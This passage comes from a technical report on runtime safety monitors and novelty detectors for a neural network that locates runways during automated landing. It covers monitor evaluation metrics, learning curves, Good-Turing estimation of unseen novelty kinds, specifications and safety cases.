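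- Safety gain is the average safety with the monitor minus the average safety without it.
- Residual hazard is the average safety with a perfect component minus the average safety with the monitored one.
- Availability cost is the average mission progress without the monitor minus the average progress with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total hazard of the unmonitored component. Safety gain can be negative, because an unnecessary alarm 150 metres from the aiming point might startle the pilot into a worse landing than the network would have produced.

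Nobody can calculate these future sums exactly. One approach is simulation, and Ferreira and colleagues describe studies that run the same scenarios with and without the monitor, counting the dangerous behaviour avoided and the unnecessary interventions. Dario and colleagues use a simpler approach for the runway network. They judge each image separately and count the network's output as either right or wrong, which leaves four possibilities:

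| | Monitor rejects | Monitor accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Network wrong | Safety gain | Residual hazard |
| Network right | Availability cost | Usable output |

Each measure is then a share of all images. This simplification treats every mistake as equally dangerous and every rejection as safe. For example, a slightly misplaced box at 3 nautical miles counts the same as a box around a taxiway just before touchdown.

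Guerin and colleagues stress that such choices are assumptions about the system and that engineers need to justify them, along with the claim that the test images represent the operating conditions. They also warn that results for one component under one set of conditions may not hold for other components or conditions. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the same three measures to a monitor for a car's perception system.

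### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tested their three monitors on the 2,212 synthetic images. The ODD monitor checks position and attitude, and the OOD monitor is the four-feature detector. The model-scope monitor examines the network's internal values just before the output. During training, it groups the values from correct detections and records the range of each group. It then raises an alarm if a new detection's values fall outside all these ranges.

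All figures in the table are percentages of the 2,212 images. For comparison, the last column gives the calculated safety gain of a monitor that rejects the same number of images at random.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Gain from random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 0 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 4.1 |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 3.9 |
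| Model scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 7.0 |
| ODD and model scope | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 5.6 |
| OOD and model scope | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 5.5 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 8.2 |

With all three monitors, the share of images with a hazardous output fell from 20.2 to 10.5 percent, while the system rejected usable outputs on 31.1 percent of images. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other. The three separate gains add up to 12.7 percentage points, more than the combined drop of 9.7, so some mistakes set off more than one monitor, but each monitor also caught mistakes the others missed.

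The three monitors together rejected 40.8 percent of the images. Rejecting that many at random would have caught 8.2 of the 9.7 percentage points of error that the monitors caught. The network was still wrong on 17.7 percent of the images that the system accepted, compared with 20.2 percent without monitors. Only the model-scope monitor was much better than chance, catching almost twice as many mistakes as random rejection would have.

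The ODD monitor did little better than chance because the network works almost as well outside the ODD as inside it. The network was wrong on 22 percent of the images that the monitor rejected and on 20 percent of the rest. These rejections were still correct under the written rules, since the engineers make no claim about the network's reliability outside the ODD, but the availability cost counts them as a loss. A team could avoid this by removing images outside the ODD from the test set before evaluating the other monitors.

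### The same monitors on corrupted images

Dario and colleagues then applied five software corruptions, each at three severities, to all 2,212 images. The ODD monitor can't respond to these corruptions, so the table shows selected results for only the other two monitors, again as percentages of all images.

| Corruption | Network wrong | OOD: residual hazard | OOD: availability cost | Model scope: residual hazard | Model scope: availability cost |
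|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, mild | 28.1 | 4.3 | 57.2 | 21.5 | 8.5 |
| Defocus blur, mild | 24.6 | 17.3 | 26.7 | 19.2 | 8.2 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6 | 32.7 | 13.4 | 32.6 | 10.8 |
| Fog, heavy | 29.3 | 1.2 | 66.6 | 21.3 | 9.0 |
| Noise, mild | 31.9 | 0 | 67.9 | 28.0 | 11.4 |
| Noise, heavy | 81.6 | 0 | 18.4 | 76.9 | 8.5 |

The OOD monitor now removed most of the hazard, although on ordinary images it had been little better than chance. In 6 of the 15 conditions it left no residual hazard, but it did so by rejecting at least 99.8 percent of the images. With mild noise, more than two-thirds of the images it rejected had a correct box.

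The monitor's weak point was frosted blur. At medium severity, the blur nearly doubled the network's error rate, but the monitor raised an alarm on 19 percent of images, the same as without corruption. The blur apparently didn't push the four features past their limits.

The model-scope monitor was the most efficient on ordinary images but performed badly here. In heavy noise, the network was wrong on 81.6 percent of images, and the monitor caught only 4.7 percentage points of that. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 10.8 points. The monitor may have missed so many errors because it examines the values behind each detected box. If noise prevents the network from finding any runway, there is no box to examine, so the monitor raises no alarm even though the output is wrong.

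Dario and colleagues consider the OOD monitor's high rejection rate acceptable because corrupted images are rare in practice. The base rate supports this. If 1 image in 100 had heavy noise and the rest were ordinary, the monitor's overall loss of availability would be about 15.0 percent, the same as with no noisy images. Almost all of the loss comes from ordinary images, so the team needs to improve the monitor's performance on those.

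### Choosing a threshold by its costs

The three measures can also guide the choice of threshold, once the team decides how much worse it is to accept a wrong output than to reject a correct one. If accepting a wrong output costs *c* times as much, the cost per 100 images is

*c* × residual hazard + availability cost.

The table applies this to the uncorrupted runway images, with the lowest cost in each column in bold. Rejecting every image, which amounts to not using the network, always has a cost of 79.8.

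| Monitors | *c* = 1 | *c* = 3 | *c* = 4.5 | *c* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | **20.2** | 60.6 | 90.9 | 202.0 |
| Model scope | 22.8 | **55.2** | 79.5 | 168.6 |
| ODD and model scope | 33.0 | 58.4 | **77.5** | 147.3 |
| All three | 41.6 | 62.6 | 78.4 | 136.1 |
| Reject every image | 79.8 | 79.8 | 79.8 | **79.8** |

Using all three monitors is never the best option, at any value of *c*. Once a wrong output is about five times as bad as a lost correct one, not using the network is better. For a landing aircraft, the ratio is surely much higher than five. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

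The calculation understates the network's performance, because the 70 percent overlap rule counts many nearly correct boxes as errors, and a real system would combine evidence from many frames. Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate their categories and reported a single setting for each. A team developing a product would try a range of thresholds and plot residual hazard against availability cost.

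The same costs determine where on that plot to stop. Rejecting an image is worthwhile when the network's probability of being wrong on it is greater than

1/(1 + *c*).

With *c* = 1,000, the system should reject any image that the network has more than about a 0.1 percent chance of getting wrong. The team therefore needs to know how often the network is wrong at each novelty score in order to set the threshold. Measuring this requires labelled images with scores close to the threshold.

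## Learning curves and how much data is enough

Images are expensive to collect and label, so the runway team wants to know in advance how many it needs. For an ordinary component, designers estimate this by fitting a formula to the early part of a learning curve, then extending the curve to decide when to stop collecting. Loog and Viering (2022), in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, average the curve over many random training sets because any single set could be unusually good or bad.

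A novelty detector has two learning curves. The nominal curve plots detection performance against the amount of nominal data, and the novelty curve plots it against the number of known novelties used in training. Adding thousands of clear images of ordinary runways to the nominal data may not change the novelty curve.

### Rare patterns in nominal data

Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2016), in *Finite Sample Complexity of Rare Pattern Anomaly Detection*, worked out how much data one family of detectors needs. A pattern is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "the stripes are red" or "the brightness is between 0.2 and 0.3". If *P(h)* is the probability that a random input has pattern *h*, an input is an outlier when

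*P(h)* ≤ *r* for at least one pattern *h* that it has,

where *r* is a rarity limit chosen by the designer. Detailed patterns are automatically rarer than simple ones. To compensate, Siddiqui and colleagues divide *P(h)* by *U(h)*, the pattern's probability under a reference distribution, usually one that treats all possible inputs as equally likely.

The detector estimates these frequencies from *N* training examples. No finite sample can separate a frequency just below *r* from one just above it, so the theory allows a tolerance *ε*. The detector must raise an alarm on every outlier and accept every input whose patterns all have frequencies above *r* + *ε*. Between these limits, either response is acceptable. For a list of |*H*| patterns, the detector meets this requirement with probability at least 1 − *δ* if

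*N* ≥ (2 / (*ε*² *U*ₘᵢₙ²)) ln(2|*H*| / *δ*),

where *U*ₘᵢₙ is the smallest reference probability of any pattern on the list.

Suppose the runway team records 20 yes-or-no attributes for each image. The team compares plain frequencies, so *U* = 1, and chooses *r* = 1 percent, *ε* = 2 percent and *δ* = 5 percent.

| Patterns on the list | Number of patterns | Images needed |
|---|---|---|
| Single attributes | 20 | 33,400 |
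| Combinations of up to two | 210 | 45,200 |
| All combinations | 1,048,576 | 87,800 |

The longest list has 50,000 times as many patterns as the shortest but requires fewer than three times as many images, because every image helps to estimate all the frequencies. Greater precision increases the number of images far more, since halving *ε* quadruples every number in the last column.

The reference distribution can increase the required number of images even more. If all combinations of the 20 attributes are equally likely under it, a pattern that specifies all 20 has *U* = 2⁻²⁰, and the required number of images grows about a trillionfold. With at most two attributes per pattern, it grows only 16-fold. Siddiqui and colleagues leave *U*ₘᵢₙ out of the short statement of their theorem, which makes long patterns appear to need fewer images than they do.

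Measurements on a continuous scale allow infinitely many patterns, so the VC dimension replaces the list's length. With *d* features, the VC dimension is 2*d* for boxes with sides along the feature axes and at most (*d*² + 3*d*)/2 for ellipsoids. With 1,000 features, that is 2,000 for boxes and at most 501,500 for ellipsoids.

The guarantee covers only the patterns on the list. If "the stripes are red" is on the list and no nominal image has red stripes, the detector raises an alarm the first time they appear. If no pattern on the list depends on colour, adding nominal images will not help it detect red stripes. The detector will also raise an alarm on scenes that are rare but harmless, such as a runway beside a lake if only 0.5 percent of the images show one.

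### How quickly detection levels off

At the same tolerance, the theorem for boxes requires about 72 million images for just four features. Real detectors need far fewer examples. Siddiqui and colleagues measured learning curves on three datasets with 9, 10 and 50 features, using 16 to 32,768 training examples and repeating each measurement 50 times. In every case, the AUROC had nearly reached its final value by about 1,024 examples. The number of features made little difference, but more detailed patterns slowed learning slightly.

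That figure understates the total because it includes only the examples used to estimate the patterns' frequencies, not the separate data the researchers used to generate the patterns.

*Normality Constraint Learning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that far fewer samples can be enough for time series, such as readings from industrial sensors. The researchers started with large pretrained models that reconstruct or forecast a series. These models can reproduce anomalies as accurately as normal readings, which makes their error a poor novelty score. The researchers left each model unchanged and trained a small add-on that pulls its output towards the patterns in a few normal samples. When they varied the number of samples from 1 to 20, about five were enough to come close to the final performance on all ten datasets.

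The pretrained models had already learned from a huge amount of other data, so the five samples are not all the data required. The curve also stops at 20 samples, so "final" performance means performance at 20. The runway team could hope for a similarly short curve only if its pretrained features already captured how ordinary runways vary.

A curve can also level off at a poor result. In Zhou and colleagues' main experiments, eight models with the add-on averaged between 0.28 and 0.34 on a precision-based score for which 1 is perfect. The toy component that ignores colour has a flat curve at chance level for red stripes. A flat nominal curve therefore means that more of the same data won't help, but the data may still not be enough.

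The team should plot its nominal curve against the number of runways, because images of the same runway are very similar. It could train the detector on 3, 6, 11 and then all 22 runways, and test each version on runways it was not trained on. If false alarms are still falling at 22, images of new runways are worth buying. Images from more approaches to the same 22 would probably add little.

### When more nominal data makes detection worse

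Loog and Viering collected cases in which more training data makes performance worse. In "peaking", performance worsens and then recovers as the data grows. In "dipping", it never recovers, even with unlimited data. Anomaly detectors based on distance to the nearest training examples can dip. Loog and Viering's explanation is that designers judge these detectors by AUROC, which the method doesn't optimise.

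Siddiqui and colleagues found that, on data from the space shuttle, a score that averaged the frequencies of an input's patterns got steadily worse as the training set grew. With few examples, the score varied a lot from one training set to another, and the variation happened to favour the true anomalies. More data removed the variation, so the score lost this advantage.

Adapting a pretrained detector can have the same result. Zhou and colleagues tested three models built specifically for anomaly detection before and after showing them five normal samples. TimeRCD scored lower on all ten datasets afterwards. DADA improved on five datasets and got worse on the other five, with changes as large as a rise from 0.06 to 0.37 and a fall from 0.60 to 0.43.

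A larger nominal data set is also more likely to contain novelties that nobody noticed. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the team's "ordinary" images shows red stripes, and the detector measures distance to the nearest training image in features that capture colour. A random set of 300 images has a 26 percent chance of including at least one red-striped image, and a set of 10,000 almost certainly will. Other red-striped images will then be close to a training example and get low scores, so the detector will accept them. But ten examples among 10,000 may be too few to teach the runway network to handle red stripes.

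### A learning curve over kinds of novelty

Designers can also train a detector on the novelties they have. Outlier exposure, a method from 2018, does this by training a classifier on two collections at once. The classifier learns to label nominal images correctly and to be unsure about a set of other images, the outliers. Its training loss has the form

*L* = *L*(nominal) + *λ L*(outliers),

where the second term is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability, and *λ* sets how much that term counts. The designers hope that the classifier will then be unsure about novelties it has never seen.

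The National Academies committee's novelty curve measures how far that hope is justified, but the committee doesn't say whether to count images or kinds. Kinds are the useful unit, because the team wants to predict what the detector will do with a kind that nobody has collected. A procedure for drawing the curve could run as follows:

1. Group the known novelties by cause, keeping close relatives such as red and orange stripes in one kind.
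2. Choose some kinds at random for testing, and set aside nominal images to go with them.
3. Train the detector on 2, 4, 8 and 16 of the remaining kinds. Keep the total number of novel images the same each time, so that the curve shows the effect of variety and not of quantity.
4. Set each version's threshold on nominal images for the same false-alarm rate, then measure its miss rate on every test kind.
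5. Repeat with new random splits and average the results.
6. Fit a formula to the averages and extend it.

Suppose the team has 26 kinds and uses 10 of them for testing in each split. The measurements below are invented. Curve A is a power law that falls towards zero, and curve B is one that falls towards a floor of 10 percent. For *m* kinds,

A: miss rate = 0.70 *m*^(−0.4)

B: miss rate = 0.10 + 0.64 *m*^(−0.57).

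| Kinds used in training | Measured miss rate | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.1% | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| 4 | 39.6% | 40.2% | 39.0% |
| 8 | 30.0% | 30.5% | 29.6% |
| 16 | 23.1% | 23.1% | 23.2% |
| 32 | – | 17.5% | 18.9% |
| 100 | – | 11.1% | 14.6% |
| 1,000 | – | 4.4% | 11.2% |

Both curves fit every measurement to within about 0.6 percentage points, far less than the error expected with ten test kinds. But to meet a required miss rate of 5 percent, the team needs about 730 kinds according to curve A, while no number is enough according to curve B. A floor on the miss rate is quite plausible, because the encoder may discard some changes whatever the detector trains on.

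The two curves still agree fairly well at 32 kinds, so the team can use the fit to decide whether doubling its collection is worthwhile. The team can also test its formula by fitting the first three points and predicting the fourth. Measurements that end at 16 kinds provide almost no support for a requirement that depends on the curve at 1,000.

Repeating the random splits makes the result depend less on any one split, but it can't make up for having only 26 kinds. If all 26 are easy to detect, every split will be easy too.

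### Variety and quantity

A novelty curve averaged over several kinds of novelty can hide the fact that detection gets worse for some of them. In *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) compared detectors trained only on normal data with versions also trained on one known class of anomaly. They measured detection separately for each of the other anomaly classes.

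In one test on clothing photographs, tops were the normal images and shirts, which look similar, were the known anomaly. Training on shirts improved detection of similar garments such as pullovers, but detection of dissimilar items such as boots stayed the same or became significantly worse. The effect was stronger on data about radio-frequency misuse. Detection of the known anomaly and a close relative rose from almost zero to more than 93 percent, while detection of two dissimilar kinds fell by more than 50 percent.

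The harm was much smaller when the known anomaly looked unlike the normal data. With trainers as the known anomaly, the detector caught at least about 80 percent of trainers, sandals, boots and bags, and its results on other items hardly changed. Ye and colleagues suggest that anomalies close to the normal data force larger changes in the score, which affect other anomalies unevenly. Training on shirts and trainers together helped with most classes, but detection of trousers got worse at all three ratios the researchers tried.

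For the runway team, a thousand more images of one odd marking could therefore make the detector worse at finding vehicles. These experiments favour variety, although training on two known classes did not prevent every drop in performance. They mostly changed which anomalies the detector trained on, so they don't measure how much variety matters compared with quantity. The team could measure that by training one detector on 2 kinds of anomaly with 500 images each and another on 20 kinds with 50 each, then testing both on the same unseen kinds.

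A large set of outliers doesn't guarantee broad coverage either. In the search described earlier, Yoon and colleagues found images that an outlier-exposure detector handled badly.

Known anomalies help most when later ones resemble them. In *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a deliberately simple network on labelled anomalies and tested it on later parts of the same five datasets. Its average score was 39 percent higher than that of methods trained only on normal data, and they report that the advantage persisted with fewer labelled events. Splitting the data by time keeps the test data separate but doesn't ensure that the later anomalies are of new kinds, since a machine that overheated in March may overheat again in June. The runway team should expect a smaller benefit on markings it has never seen.

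### Counting kinds instead of images

Suppose the team tests the finished detector on one image from each of 60 independent kinds, none of them used in training, and it misses none. By the binomial formula used earlier for false alarms, the highest miss rate *p* that is consistent with this result at 95 percent confidence satisfies

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05,

which gives *p* = 4.9 percent. A perfect result on 60 kinds still allows the detector to miss almost one novelty in twenty.

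Now the team takes 100 images of each kind, 6,000 in all, and again finds no misses. Treating the images as independent would lower the limit to 0.05 percent. But if the detector responds to red stripes in one image, it will probably respond to them in the other 99, so the extra images provide little evidence about how it would respond to a sixty-first kind.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If *ρ* is the correlation between results on two images of the same kind, then *K* kinds with *b* images each are worth about

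*Kb* / (1 + (*b* − 1)*ρ*)

independent images. With *ρ* = 0.5, the 6,000 images are worth 119. Even with *ρ* = 0.1 they are worth only 550. The team can't estimate *ρ* from a test without misses, because every result is the same, so the safe course is to assume *ρ* = 1 and count kinds.

| Independent kinds tested, none missed | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
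| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Counted strictly, the invented list of ten dimensions has ten kinds, not 30, because the unusual levels within a dimension are not independent. Yellow, orange and red stripes are related, as are light, moderate and heavy wear. The team therefore does not belong on the second row, and a perfect test leaves a limit of 26 percent. One miss also matters more than it would among thousands of images. Detecting 59 out of 60 instead of all 60 raises the limit from 4.9 to 7.7 percent.

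Extra images of each kind still help show where a detector fails, for instance whether it misses red stripes only at long range.

### The chance that the next novelty is of an unseen kind

The novelty curve estimates how often the detector misses an unseen kind, but not how often unseen kinds turn up. For that, the team can use a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, now known as Good-Turing estimation. If the team has observed *n* novelties, and *N₁* kinds appear exactly once among them, then

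P(next novelty is of an unseen kind) ≈ *N₁* / *n*.

Imagine that people reviewing a random sample of flight recordings find 200 novelties of 35 kinds:

| Times seen | Number of kinds | Novelties |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 12 | 12 |
| Twice | 5 | 10 |
| Three times | 4 | 12 |
| More often | 14 | 166 |

The estimate is 12/200, or 6 percent. It works by treating one of the 200 novelties, chosen at random, as if it were a new observation. For 12 of the 200, none of the other 199 is of the same kind. With these counts, a standard approximation gives a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the true chance could easily be 2 or 10 percent.

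The team can combine this estimate with its measured miss rates. If *u* is the chance of an unseen kind,

overall miss rate = (1 − *u*) × (miss rate on known kinds) + *u* × (miss rate on unseen kinds).

With *u* = 6 percent and miss rates of 5 and 20 percent, the overall rate is 4.7 + 1.2 = 5.9 percent.

Capture-recapture, described earlier for comparing two teams' lists, estimates how many kinds are missing. Good-Turing estimation estimates the combined probability of the missing kinds. It works even if some kinds are harder to find than others, but it needs a random sample of real events. It doesn't work on a brainstormed list, because each kind appears there only once and the formula would put the chance of an unseen kind at 100 percent.

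A log of the detector's own alarms isn't a sound basis for the estimate either. If the detector never responds to red stripes, the estimate will leave them out, and the team needs to know about the kinds of novelty that the detector misses. The reviewers in the example therefore looked at random recordings, whether or not there had been an alarm. They could still overlook a novelty that people don't notice.

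A single earlier example may not be enough for the detector to handle a kind reliably. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good-Turing idea to kinds with too little data, and uses it to estimate the risk of deploying a learned model. The classical formula already gives the combined probability of kinds seen exactly *k* times as about

(*k* + 1) *N*ₖ₊₁ / *n*.

If the runway team wants at least three examples of every kind, it adds the results for kinds seen zero times, once and twice, which gives 12/200 + 10/200 + 12/200 = 17 percent. About one future novelty in six would be of a kind with fewer than three examples.

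Tests of self-driving cars commonly measure coverage instead. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) divides the number of scenario classes found in recorded drives by the number of classes in a model that engineers wrote. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) applies its own coverage measures to more than 200,000 scenarios from recorded traffic and finds that coverage can reach 100 percent under certain conditions. It leaves the completeness of the recordings themselves to future research.

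Good-Turing estimation could contribute to that research. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* also counts how often each class occurs, which the formula needs. If many classes occurred only once, the next drive would have a good chance of containing an unseen class. The estimate would still depend on how finely the engineers divide scenarios, since splitting one class into ten tends to produce more classes seen once.

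### Whether known novelties represent future ones

The extrapolated curve, the limit from 60 kinds and the Good-Turing estimate all assume that the known novelties are a representative sample of future ones. As the National Academies committee points out, the same is true of any probability of novelty that the detector outputs, because engineers would calibrate it on known novelties too.

The committee is right that no test can confirm the assumption in advance, since future novelties aren't available to compare. But the team can find evidence against it. Suppose camera engineers proposed half of the known kinds and airport staff the other half. The team trains the detector on some of the engineers' kinds, and it misses 10 percent of the engineers' remaining kinds but 40 percent of the airport staff's. The engineers' list was then a poor guide to the airport staff's novelties, so the team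 has little reason to trust the combined list as a guide to novelties from a third source.

The team could run a similar check by date, building the detector and its novelty curve from kinds recorded by, say, 2020, then comparing the predicted miss rate with the actual rate on kinds first recorded later. If the predicted rate was 10 percent and the actual rate is 25 percent, the method has already failed once. A good match would be encouraging, but the next few years may bring more surprises than the past few did. The check also requires pretrained features no newer than the cutoff; otherwise, the detector may already have learned from the later kinds.

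The team can also calculate how much damage a failure of the assumption would do. If a share *q* of future novelties is unlike anything in the collection, and the detector misses all of these, the miss rate is

(1 − *q*)*m* + *q*,

where *m* is the measured rate. For *m* = 5 percent, the result is 14.5 percent when *q* is 10 percent and 52.5 percent when *q* is half. The team can't measure *q*, but it can work out how large a value the rest of the landing system could tolerate.

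A stronger check is possible if the system can observe before it acts. An airline could install the camera on ordinary flights and record every approach while the pilots land as usual. Novelties in these recordings come from the real operating environment rather than someone's imagination, so the team can compare them with its collection before the component guides an aircraft. But if 1 approach in 1,000 contains a novelty, finding 60 takes about 60,000 approaches, and some of the 60 will be repeats of the same kind. The recordings will also miss any marking that an airport paints after recording ends.

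## Writing the detector into a specification and a safety argument

A usable specification for a novelty detector states, before testing starts, which inputs the detector must accept, which it must reject, and what counts as a failure. The runway team can write one from its list of dimensions, its graded test images and the network's measured performance.

### A specification for the runway detector

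The operating conditions below follow the landing dataset. The other figures, including the visibility limit, are invented.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Component protected | The runway network, as trained on a named set of 6,410 images of 22 runways |
| ODD | The six ranges of position and attitude listed earlier; daylight with visibility of at least 10 km; one approach runway, fully in view, with a piano |
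| Must accept | Images inside the ODD that vary only in ways the training images do |
| Must reject | Kinds of image on which the network's share of correct boxes is more than 10 percentage points below its share on ordinary images |
| Alarm rule | Score five images a second; raise an alarm when three of the last five exceed *τ* |
| Time to alarm | At most 1 second after the novelty becomes visible |
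| Fallback | Beyond 0.5 nautical miles, hand control to the pilot; closer in, climb away automatically |

The team then sets limits for each dimension. The table shows five of them, and its percentages are of whole approaches. The detector may flag or accept levels between the limits, such as moderate wear.

| Dimension | Must accept | Must reject | False alarms, at most | Misses, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
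| Visibility | 10 km or more | 2 km or less | 1% | 1% |
| Stripe colour | White | Yellow, orange, red | 1% | 5% |
| Stripe wear | None, light | Heavy | 2% | 10% |
| Dirt on lens | None, specks | Film | 2% | 5% |
| Sun height | All daylight levels | None | 2% | No limit |

A limit is useful only if the team can test it. By the calculation used earlier for false alarms, testing a 1 percent limit requires 299 independent approaches without an error, while testing a 10 percent limit requires 29. The team can simulate fog over hundreds of runways but may struggle to find many with heavily worn stripes.

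The limits apply to whole approaches because, as shown earlier, a low false-alarm rate per image can still mean an alarm on most landings. The alarm rule reduces this problem by requiring three images above the threshold within any five. At five images a second, an approach contains 375 images. If each ordinary image had a 1 percent chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, fewer than 0.4 percent of approaches would trigger a false alarm. If each novel image had an 80 percent chance of exceeding the threshold, the rule would still catch the novelty within one second 94 percent of the time.

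For this reason, *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) suggests requiring several high-risk inputs before a warning. But the rule would not help if an ordinary runway with odd pavement exceeded the threshold in every image.

The fallback depends on how much time is left. At 140 knots the aircraft covers 72 metres a second. If the alarm takes 1 second and the pilot needs 10 seconds to take over, the aircraft travels 792 metres, or 0.43 nautical miles, before the pilot has control. The specification therefore changes the fallback from pilot takeover to an automatic climb at 0.5 nautical miles. The climb does not require the camera, but it needs its own safety analysis.

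A system can also have several fallbacks for different levels of performance. Vardal and colleagues did this for a component that reads speed signs. The car drives normally while the component's accuracy is at least 70 percent, limits its speed when accuracy is between 40 and 70 percent, and stops or hands over control when accuracy is below 40 percent. To train a monitor, they applied 25 combinations of haze and blur, with five levels of each, to 4,110 images. They measured the component's accuracy on each combination and trained a second network to predict from a single image which of the three accuracy ranges applies.

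The monitor chose the right band for 92 percent of test images. A monitor that always chose "normal" would have scored 60 percent, because 15 of the 25 combinations were in that band. The test images had the same haze and blur levels as the training images, and the random split put versions of the same photographs in both sets. The result therefore supports the method only for known kinds of degradation.

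Finally, the runway team lists the cases for which it makes no claim:

- changes that don't show in the image, such as clear ice
- vehicles and other obstacles, which another component must find
- the network's mistakes on ordinary images
- deliberate attacks
- kinds of novelty that are not on the team's list, which the detector may catch but at no promised rate.

Kaakai and colleagues are more pessimistic about unlisted kinds. They attribute novelty to parameters missing from the ODD, and warn that monitors may be unable to detect it. They argue that if a monitor could detect it, engineers would have included the missing parameter in the ODD. This does not follow for a learned detector, which might respond to red paint even if nobody thought to list paint. But nobody can promise that it will, so the exclusion should stay. Kaakai and colleagues recommend searching thoroughly for missing parameters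 and checking the output, since a novel input sometimes produces a value outside the possible range.

### Following the specification through the V-model

Safety engineers often plan a project as a V. The left side goes down from system requirements to component design, and the bottom is implementation. The right side goes up through verification, which checks the product against its specification, and validation, which checks that it suits its purpose.

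The runway team starts from a hazard, such as touching down beside the runway, and derives requirements for each part of the system to prevent it. Kaakai and colleagues similarly allocate operating conditions from each level of the system to the one below. The level directly above the model is the "constituent", which groups one or more models with the software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs. A constituent may have a wider ODD than its model. In their take-off example, the constituent covers airports as low as 1,300 feet below sea level, but the model covers only those at or above sea level because there is too little data for lower ones.

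This arrangement suits a novelty detector. If the runway network and its detector form one constituent, a foggy image can lie outside the network's ODD but inside the constituent's, because the constituent is meant to reject such images. The network must give a correct box on every image in its own ODD, while the constituent must give either a correct box or an alarm on every image in its ODD.

**Data collection.** For each scenario, the designers specify how much data they need and how it must vary. The verification team does the same independently, and the National Academies committee wants different people to manage the verification data. Separate teams can catch processing errors. Kaakai and colleagues describe a scaling error that turns an altitude of 20,000 feet into 2,000, which makes a point far outside the take-off domain look ordinary. Such errors are hard to find by examining the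 dataset alone, but a second team with its own software is unlikely to make the same one.

**Training.** The designers train the network and the detector. If errors remain, the committee advises them to separate those caused by too little data from those caused by noise, such as blurred images or badly placed labels, because more images reduce only the first kind. The committee also wants lower error rates in scenarios where a mistake does more harm. The runway designers could give extra weight to approaches with a parallel taxiway, where a misplaced box might lead the aircraft to the wrong strip. After training, the designers freeze the network, the detector and the threshold together.

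**Verification.** The verification team uses its own images to test the frozen constituent and reports results for each scenario, so that good results in common conditions cannot hide a failure in a rare one. It also checks whether the constituent relies on shortcuts. The committee mentions a classifier that told bears from dogs by the snow in the background, and suggests altering backgrounds and other irrelevant details to reveal such shortcuts. The runway team could recolour distant fields and check that the novelty score barely changes.

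If the detector fails on red stripes, the designers will want to see the images, and once they have seen them, red stripes are no longer a held-out kind. The verification team therefore needs other held-out kinds in reserve, and it should decide in advance how much detail to give the designers after a failure.

### From test results to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hodge and colleagues reviewed how OOD detection can contribute to such arguments. They stress that the claims hold only within the stated operating conditions, and they want evidence that the system will remain safe as those conditions change.

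The runway team's main claim is that novel inputs will very rarely lead the aircraft to follow a wrong runway position. The table breaks this into smaller claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Can testing before deployment settle the assumption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list includes every dimension that matters | Hazard analysis and two independent lists | The teams do not share a blind spot | No |
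| False alarms stay within their limits | Approaches to runways not used in training | Ordinary conditions do not drift | No, but later recordings can reveal drift |
| Misses stay within their limits for listed kinds | The verification team's images | Synthetic novelties affect the detector as real ones do | Partly, with real photographs |
| The detector also catches most unlisted kinds | Tests on whole kinds held out of training | Known kinds represent future ones | No |
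| The fallback works in time | Timing tests and simulator trials | Pilots react in flight as they did in the trials | Partly |

Testing before deployment can't replace the "no" entries, but the team can make the argument depend on them less. The claim about unlisted kinds would matter less if the team restricted landings to recently photographed and inspected runways and required airports to report new paint before applying it. The system could then land at fewer airports.

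A rough calculation shows how much the detector can contribute. Suppose that 1 approach in 10,000 contains a novelty, the network is wrong on half of these, the detector misses 10 percent of the wrong outputs, and a cross-check against other navigation equipment fails to catch 1 percent of the rest. The chance that the aircraft follows a wrong position is

10⁻⁴ × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻⁸

per approach. Aviation's target for catastrophic failures is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, so for a one-hour flight the result is 50 times too high if every such error is catastrophic. Without the detector it would be 500 times too high.

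The detector would need a miss rate of 0.2 percent to close the gap alone. Demonstrating that rate for unseen kinds would mean testing about 1,500 independent kinds without a miss, and no team is likely to have that many. The cross-check and the rest of the landing system therefore have to provide most of the protection.

The team must also measure each factor among the cases that got past the previous stage. If the detector uses the network's own features, the novelties that cause the network to err may be the ones the detector misses. The detector could then miss 10 percent of all novelties but 60 percent of the dangerous ones, which would make the final figure six times worse.

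### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

In 2024, the European aviation regulator EASA issued guidance for machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, the guidance identifies three things to monitor during operation: the model's input, its output, and its internal representation of the situation. Some of these provisions are still labelled "anticipated". The four-feature detector monitors the input, and a check on the shape of the runway box would monitor the output. There are fewer established methods for monitoring the internal representation than for the other two.

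EASA has since begun to turn its guidance into rules. In notice NPA 2025-07, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second notice, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to the rules for particular aviation domains. EASA (2026), a paper for a September 2026 conference, still described the third issue of the guidance as "proposed".

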